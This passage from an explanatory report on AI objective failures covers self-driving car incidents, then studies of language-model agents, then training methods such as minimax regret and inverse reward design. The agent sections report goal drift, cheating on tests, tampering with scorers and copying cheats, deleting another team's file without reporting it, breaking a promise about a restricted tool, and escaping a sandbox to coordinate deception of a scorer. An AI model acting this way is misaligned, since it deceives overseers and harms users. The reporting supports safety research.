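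Koopman also criticises the Cruise car's behaviour before the crash. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a trained part of the software predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk, partly because people do unexpected things. A part trained only to predict accurately can make accurate predictions and still leave the car going too fast, unless another part allows for unexpected behaviour.

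Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the car would have had to start braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. An attentive human driver would probably have hit her too, but Exponent accepts that such a driver would not then have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and wrote that an updated car would have stayed still. By contrast, the defect in an earlier recall, described in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, was purely a capability failure. The software could mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, and better prediction is enough to fix that.

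### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began driving past such buses after stopping or slowing for them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a conflict between two aims. The software was supposed to keep a car still for a school bus with its signals on, but also to keep it out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on.

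The second aim had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour began with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions sometimes implied that the car was in the way, and the software then ranked getting out of the way above staying still.

This is the clearest example here of unintended misspecification. The ranking was already wrong before August, but the earlier predictions had not exposed the error. Alegre and colleagues' traffic signals had a similar safeguard: a 50-second limit on green lights stopped a poor reward from stranding traffic on a side street. If one part of a system hides a flaw in another, improving the first part can expose the flaw.

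The mistaken predictions also contributed. Even if Waymo had trained the new prediction method on data, misjudging what a bus is about to do reflects a lack of skill and doesn't show that the car had acquired a goal of its own.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

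### After the school-bus fix

The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about software updates. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. By January the district had counted about two dozen violations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), and Education Week (2026) reported that violations had continued after the December recall. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

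One of the later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an empty Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

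The car had stopped and asked the agent about the fact on which the rule depends. If the agent had answered correctly, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. So this looks like a failure of perception by both the car and the agent, and changing the priority of the two aims would not have prevented it. To someone on the bus, it would have looked much like the incidents in September, so an engineer can't tell from a count of violations what to fix.

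Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to its investigation. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update.

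That may mean the fix failed, but other causes, like the one on 12 January, may have been involved, or the period after the update may simply have included far more school days. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is not public, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging, though schools were closed for much of that time and not every violation leads to a citation, as with the first one Waymo identified, on 22 September 2025.

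### Which failures become public

Crashes are much more likely to become known than other failures. Products Liability Law Reporter's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024) describes the main federal rule, an NHTSA order that requires companies to report specified crashes within a day of learning about them. The order does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Those violations became public largely because Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing traffic, and because a television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of one. Few crosswalks have cameras, so a car that regularly failed to yield to pedestrians could go unnoticed for longer.

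Company records contain many more near misses than crash reports do. NHTSA began investigating Cruise after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, says that Cruise then identified 2,759 relevant reports. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five involved a collision with one. Many of the other conflicts may have been harmless, but an engineer checking whether the cars had learned a wrong goal would want to study them, because they show what the cars tend to do when nobody gets hurt.

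Even a report of a serious crash can omit the most important fact. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although more than 100 employees knew by the morning after the crash. The law firm's investigation found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, and Cruise employees said that NHTSA received the full video that day. But the written reports described an ordinary collision and left out the car's decision to pull over, so they gave readers no reason to question the rule behind that decision.

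The detailed accounts also come mostly from the companies. Waymo wrote the account of its school-bus defect, and Cruise paid for the investigations into its crash. Koopman advises readers to assume that the Cruise reports present the most favourable picture possible. The NTSB's report on Uber is more independent and is the only one of these sources that gives the software's classifications and predictions in full.

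### How often cars crash

These cases are a tiny part of what driverless cars do. Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles without a human driver by mid-2025. According to the company's own comparison, quoted in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* at the time of the recall, they had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians.

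Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. There are roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet as dangerous as average traffic would have about a 30% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death.

A good crash record is also weak evidence that a car behaves safely around school buses. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the defect, so the violations it caused did not affect the crash figures. Waymo's chief safety officer has said he is confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. He may well be right, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. Testing his claim would require data on how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped school bus, and how often each passed it.

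Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of its defect every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles in total when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate, so the crash was unlikely but not extremely so. Even the higher rate is far below the roughly one collision per kilometre that the published driving rewards would permit. Any flaw in Cruise's objective was therefore probably subtler than a crash penalty thousands of times too small.

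A flaw this rare is almost impossible to find by driving a few test cars, but it would cause collisions regularly in a large fleet. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover a billion miles, and a defect as rare as the one Cruise described would cause 10 to 100 such collisions a year.

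## Tests of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text the model works from (its *context*), and the cycle repeats until the model stops. Researchers can run the same agent on the same task hundreds of times and read everything it writes.

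An agent's objective comes from several sources. Training gives the model general habits by rewarding some kinds of output. The operator, usually a company that builds a product on the model, writes standing instructions called the *system prompt*. The user makes a request, and an automatic test often determines whether the result is acceptable.

An operator's rules and a user's request can conflict. Suppose the operator forbids code that treats test cases specially, the user asks for a program that passes every test, and one of the tests is wrong. An agent can write code that recognises the wrong test and returns that test's expected answer. This scores well on the tests but breaks the operator's rule. The written objective therefore looks faulty if we consider only the user's request, but not if we include the operator's rule.

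### Drifting away from an assigned goal

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* by having agents manage the portfolio of a fictional investment firm. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell stocks. Some stocks suited its goal and the rest suited a rival goal, such as profit.

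In one version, the agent also received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of successful competitors, all favouring the rival goal. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent spends on suitable stocks without this pressure, minus the share it spends on them under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

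When the system prompt told the agent only to maximise profits, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Drift fell sharply in every model when the prompt added that profit was the "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions. Much of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since stakeholder emails are some evidence of what a firm wants.

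In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal, then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, including some with 64 quarters of profit-seeking beforehand. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

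To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as Gopher copied the format of its worked examples, but most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

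Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift from the current portfolio, so an agent could recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable holdings − unsuitable holdings)/total budget.

An agent with 70% of its budget in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. Under pressure alone, all the newer models scored about zero for 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over partway through a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In another test they reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters, and in a further one they had the user directly contradict the operator.

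| Model | Taking over a drifting run | Operator reverses the goal | User contradicts the operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Switches | Always follows the operator |
| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Switches | Always follows the operator |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts | Keeps the old goal | Next most likely to follow the operator |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts | Switches | Mostly follows the user |
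| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifts somewhat | Keeps the old goal | Mostly follows the user |

The Gemini and Claude rows are for the standard versions. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting did switch when the operator reversed the goal. Obeying the operator in a direct conflict did not reliably predict resistance to drift, as Qwen's row shows.

When models took over after a longer goal-switching run, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but never sold the old stocks. This looks like losing track of the task, since the agents had the right goal but left part of the work undone. An agent that keeps buying stocks for the old goal is closer to goal misgeneralisation, although its wrong goal comes from its context rather than from training.

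Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the system prompt told them to put insured patients first. An agent that instead treats the sickest patients first gets a high drift score, though most people would prefer that agent. As with the insulin policy, whether a high score is bad depends on whose objective is used to judge the agent.

Some agents stop behaving coherently during long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on such tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns are capability failures, and they were not clearly related to how full the context window was.

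### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also cheat while keeping to its task. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the agent satisfies the check on its work but not the purpose of the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

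| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and two of Google's models are more than 50 points apart. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

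The measure covers several kinds of failure. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The request left out something that mattered, as with the robot that knocks over a vase. People expect an agent to fill such gaps with common sense. Other scenarios involve tampering with the program that scores the work.

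*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested whether instructions can prevent cheating. It gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges, most of which end when the agent finds a hidden string of text. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes, they searched the web for published solutions or read the answer from the testing system's files. The test is flawed because it rewards the right string however the agent obtains it.

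A strict prompt with a list of forbidden behaviour and a threat of automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, but their methods shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. In four models, a prompt against cheating seemed to increase it. But each combination of model, challenge and prompt was run only once, so the increases could be due to chance.

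The remaining cheating is harder to blame on missing instructions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes agents that mentioned the rules in their written reasoning and broke them anyway, so they had not forgotten them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, raised concerns about a prohibited action before carrying it out.

Measured rates of cheating also depend heavily on how it is counted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviewed logs from older tests. Kouremetis reports that it found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, but NIST warns that its review may have missed cases. The UK AI Security Institute, whose tests The Decoder describes, treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor misses some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth,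 Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a monitor's judgement by building ways to cheat into its tasks and using a program to detect when they are used.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many agents now work in teams and read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how this affects cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test cases and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task.

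Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One possible reason is that agents take the label as permission. Another is that the record shows them a method they would not have found themselves. Vaid found evidence for both. Without describing any method, a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record without the sentence. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, which gave them a method without permission. When an AI reviewer judged the code instead, it rejected nearly every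 cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

Cheating also carried over to new tasks, but mostly within the same conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat were given a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of them cheated. The rate was 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. The carry-over therefore seems to come mainly from what is in the context, as one would expect given that the models' weights never changed.

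Vaid then linked 256 agents in networks where each saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents sent warnings, the final share was only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

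The effect varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so neither result supports a general ranking of companies.

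Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case in which an agent found the cheat itself. The agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. One agent noticed that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true while its text stayed the same. Because the test was flawed, the checker accepted the result. The system automatically saved accepted proofs to a library that other agents consulted, so they picked up the trick as good technique, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

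### What a model learns from exploitable training tasks

The flawed tests in those experiments affected agents only while they worked, but a flawed test in training can change the model itself. In November 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid published a study of a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. The model went on to misbehave in ways that those tasks had never rewarded. The researchers also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. This is meant to make the model less likely to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. The prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated on the training tasks.

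*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later Anthropic study by Qi, Wright and colleagues, describes a model called Hacker-Opus that learned to exploit its training tasks and then took part in unauthorised cyberattacks in tests. The version from before this training never carried out such attacks, so Qi and colleagues consider reward hacking a plausible cause.

The spillover does not always happen. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two openly available models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on exploitable coding tasks. Both learned to cheat and also did so in new environments built quite differently, but neither became severely misaligned in other ways. Inoculation can fail, however. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but the spillover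 still occurred.

The clearest evidence of a wrong learned goal comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked whether a model learns to do what its user and developer want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards. In ordinary training, both goals produce the same behaviour, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun.

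To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the Python language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = use of comprehensions when the grader likes them − use when the grader dislikes them.

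If the rates were 70% and 40%, for example, the gap would be 30 points. A model that sided with the user would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues measured this at several stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, using a version without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but needed it to finish the task. Its belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it broke the promise far more late in training than early on.

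Whether this is goal misgeneralisation depends on the grading in training. If the graders always rewarded the right work, the model learned the wrong goal from a correct objective. If they sometimes accepted bad work, training directly rewarded satisfying the grader. Both may have happened. In a separate check on GPT-OSS 120b, a version trained to cheat had a grader gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original. Flawed tests can apparently strengthen the goal of satisfying the grader.

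### From staged tests to real use

Most of these results come from scenarios that researchers designed to bring out a failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes high-stakes scenarios in which agents sabotaged code or helped with fraud. Such scenarios show that a model can behave this way, but give little idea of how often it will. Arike and colleagues doubt that real agents would face two goals so neatly opposed or pressure so persistent.

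Staged tests can also make agents look safer than they are. A model that optimises for its grader's approval has an incentive to behave well whenever a task looks like a test, so a good score may not predict how it behaves when unmonitored.

Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the messages changed their behaviour.

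Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving in everyday use. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. The largest specific category was overeagerness, at 43%, followed by destructive actions at 17%. Reward hacking made up 6%. About 79% of the reports involved negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% involved severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and we can't calculate a rate of misbehaviour from them without knowing how many tasks agents completed. The figure for reward hacking is probably an underestimate, because users notice a deleted folder much sooner than a program that passes its tests without doing what it should.

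*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller collection, partly drawn from capability tests. In 25 of its cases, the agent exceeded its authority and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

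## Training methods meant to keep the intended objective

An agent that has learned the wrong goal will score badly in situations where that goal conflicts with the intended one. Engineers can include such situations in training so that the reward corrects the agent, but they have to find enough of them, often without knowing which wrong goal the agent might learn.

### How much variety is enough

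The standard way to add variety is *domain randomisation*, which means training an agent on situations drawn at random from a fixed, broad range. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, researchers trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze, each 13 by 13 squares. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes, where a proxy conflicts with the intended goal, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The reward was correct in every maze.

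| Task | Usual training maze | Distinguishing maze | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the cheese | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese somewhere else | About 10% |
| Find the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mouse still moved competently, but it went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than it could use. The low figure for the dish is surprising, because the researchers had repeated the dish's position six times in the mouse's input to make the mouse more likely to learn it as a proxy. Much longer training helped only slightly with the dish.

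In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got good results when 2% of levels had the coin in a random place, but they did not try smaller shares. The share an agent needs varies about tenfold even between similar games, and engineers have no reliable way to calculate it for a new task.

Engineers can also add variety with *distractors*, objects that the agent should ignore. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a red cross in a maze. If the maze contains nothing else, looking for anything red works as well as looking for crosses. If it also contains a red ring, an agent that looks for red will sometimes visit the ring first. Under the reward Brown and Young used in their 2026 experiments, the agent then loses 0.1 points for each wasted step.

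Brown and Young trained further agents with distractors, bringing their total to 298, and extended their model of agents' preferences to cover this kind of training.

### Letting an adversary choose the situations

In regret-based training, a second program, the *adversary*, searches for situations in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Situations that distinguish the intended objective from others therefore don't have to come up often enough by chance. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the adversary gives it more of those mazes until it learns to find the cheese.

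The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low scores. The lowest scores come from mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing from them. These mazes have zero regret, because even the best policy scores nothing there. When the researchers tried an adversary that minimised the score, the agents did not become competent in any maze.

The second theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows what ideal training of this kind would achieve. Let *G*(π, *D*) be the average regret of policy π over a mix of situations *D*. Training looks for the policy whose regret under the worst possible mix is lowest, and may stop within ε of that minimum. Then

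*G*(π, deployment) ≤ max over *D* of *G*(π, *D*) ≤ ε.

The first inequality holds because the adversary could have chosen the deployment mix. The second holds because a policy that can see the whole situation could act optimally in every situation. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and training stops within ε of that minimum.

In the earlier example, a policy that pursued the proxy passed ordinary training because only 1% of situations distinguished the proxy from the intended objective. An adversary would give the policy only those situations, and the policy would clearly fail because it loses 0.81 points in each one.

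The theorem applies even if nobody knows what the proxy is, but the adversary must be able to produce the situations that matter. For example, if a lift simulator can only generate morning traffic, the adversary can't use it to produce the evening rush.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent cannot see everything relevant. Suppose a lift controller can't tell how many people are waiting behind a lit button, and in some buildings even the best controller loses 0.3 points as a result. The adversary can then always find 0.3 points of regret, so training gives no incentive to correct a policy that loses 0.3 points in an ordinary building through avoidable mistakes. The bound for ordinary buildings rises from ε to ε + 0.3. The researchers suggest that a refined objective, which goes on to reduce regret in the remaining situations, could fix this.

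### How well the adversaries worked

The researchers tested two adversaries in the mazes. One, *prioritised level replay*, keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. It repeatedly draws new mazes from the ordinary mix, lets the mouse try them, estimates the regret for each and keeps those with the highest regret. The mouse trains only on mazes from the store. The other, ACCEL, also makes 12 small random changes to mazes from the store, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the changed mazes if their regret is high.

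With the cheese usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, while domain randomisation needed about 10%. ACCEL did best when given the exact best possible score for each maze. It then worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing mazes tested, down to one in 100,000.

In these tests, ACCEL's changes never moved the cheese away from the corner, so it had to find a rare distinguishing maze before it could make many versions of it. When the researchers let it move the cheese, it prevented the failure even though the ordinary mix contained no distinguishing mazes. This suggests that engineers need not wait for rare cases to turn up if they can list the features that might change in deployment and let an adversary vary them.

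Some trained agents that were otherwise successful still did badly when the cheese was in certain positions, which the researchers found by testing 122 positions in one maze. Regret-based training also took about twice as long as domain randomisation, 80 minutes against 40 on one graphics processor for the simpler tasks, because the agent has to try many mazes that it never trains on.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

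The adversary needs the best possible score to calculate regret. In the mazes, a program could find this score by searching for the shortest path, or by checking 21,600 orders for collecting keys and opening chests. Few real tasks allow this, so a more practical estimate of regret subtracts the agent's current average score in a situation from the best score it has ever achieved there.

This estimate failed with the keys and chests. The invented numbers below show how, counting one point for each chest opened.

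| Maze | Best possible | Best so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

When chests are scarce, a mouse that wanders around collecting keys rarely opens all three by luck. Without a high score, the adversary classes the maze as hard and returns to familiar mazes with many chests. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation, apparently because it used its extra freedom to create mazes to pursue the wrong estimates.

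The method also relies on the reward being correct in rare situations. Suppose an engineer used it to train the merging car whose written reward was mean speed. Stopping on the ramp can score higher than merging, so a car that merges properly has positive regret under that reward. The adversary would look for traffic in which stopping outscores merging by the most, and training would teach the car to stop. Regret-based training can therefore correct a wrong learned goal, but it could make a wrong reward more harmful.

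### Treating the reward as evidence

A different method allows for the reward being wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with only grass and dirt. In use, the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't mention. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. But a reward that heavily penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the robot can't tell from her choice of reward how she feels about lava.

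To formalise this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a route by its features, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and a reward by a list of weights *w*, one for each feature. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training situations. Let φ be the average features of the routes that the written reward produces in training. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that *w* is what the designer intended:

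*P*(*w* | written reward) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(β *w* · φ)/*Z*(*w*).

*P*(*w*) is how plausible *w* was beforehand, and *w* · φ is how highly *w* rates the behaviour in training. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a *w* that rates all behaviour highly gains no advantage. Since there is no lava in training, the lava entry of φ is zero for every reward Alice could have written. The lava weight therefore cancels out, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

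How the robot acts on this uncertainty matters as much as having it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each dirt square and thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100 points.

| Route | Written reward | Average of the three | Worst of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 dirt squares and 2 lava | −3 | −3 | −203 |
| 9 dirt squares | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidate reward functions drives through the lava, just like the robot that takes its reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst-case reward, which takes it round the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) has the same general aim, which it describes as choosing actions whose reward varies little between the candidates.

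Worst-case planning needs a reference point because rewards have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every route's score under one candidate reward doesn't change which route scores highest under that candidate, but it can change which candidate counts as the worst. If the reference is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the reference is the average terrain from training, the robot tends to look for a familiar sort of route. The average-terrain reference worked best in these tests, probably because the new maps were much like the training maps apart from the lava.

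### Tests and limits of inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each new map was lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava.

In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training. On the new maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot could not determine from the written reward which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

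A harder version had no indicator for lava. The robot observed 50 numbers for each square, and the designer's reward came from examples of grass, dirt and target squares. The method still worked well when the reward was calculated directly from these numbers. It did noticeably worse when a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier labelled some lava squares as targets before the robot could take into account how unusual they looked. This result is a serious concern because many real systems have a classifier in this position, as Uber's test car did.

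The method has other limits. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. The calculations require solving a planning problem many times, which is slow in a complex world. The robot can also infer the right reward only if something close to it is among the candidates, and these tests considered only weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also accepts other kinds of candidate rewards, provided their probabilities can be approximated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential, and this would also help the robot recognise unfamiliar things the designer would like.

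The formula also depends on an accurate model of how people make mistakes. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), one of the method's inventors, recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward, because this protects them against misleading patterns in the feedback. But she warns that uncertainty does not help when the feedback is systematically biased. In her example, a user asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and approves. A system that assumes the user knew what they were approving will infer that they wanted it to do this, and more feedback of the same kind will make it more confident.

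Inverse reward design has a similar difficulty with the merging car, whose reward was already wrong in training. The method protects against situations the designer did not foresee, but it assumes that the designer's reward produces good behaviour in training. Because the car stopped on the ramp in the training simulation, the method would treat its stopping as evidence that the designer wanted cars to stop.

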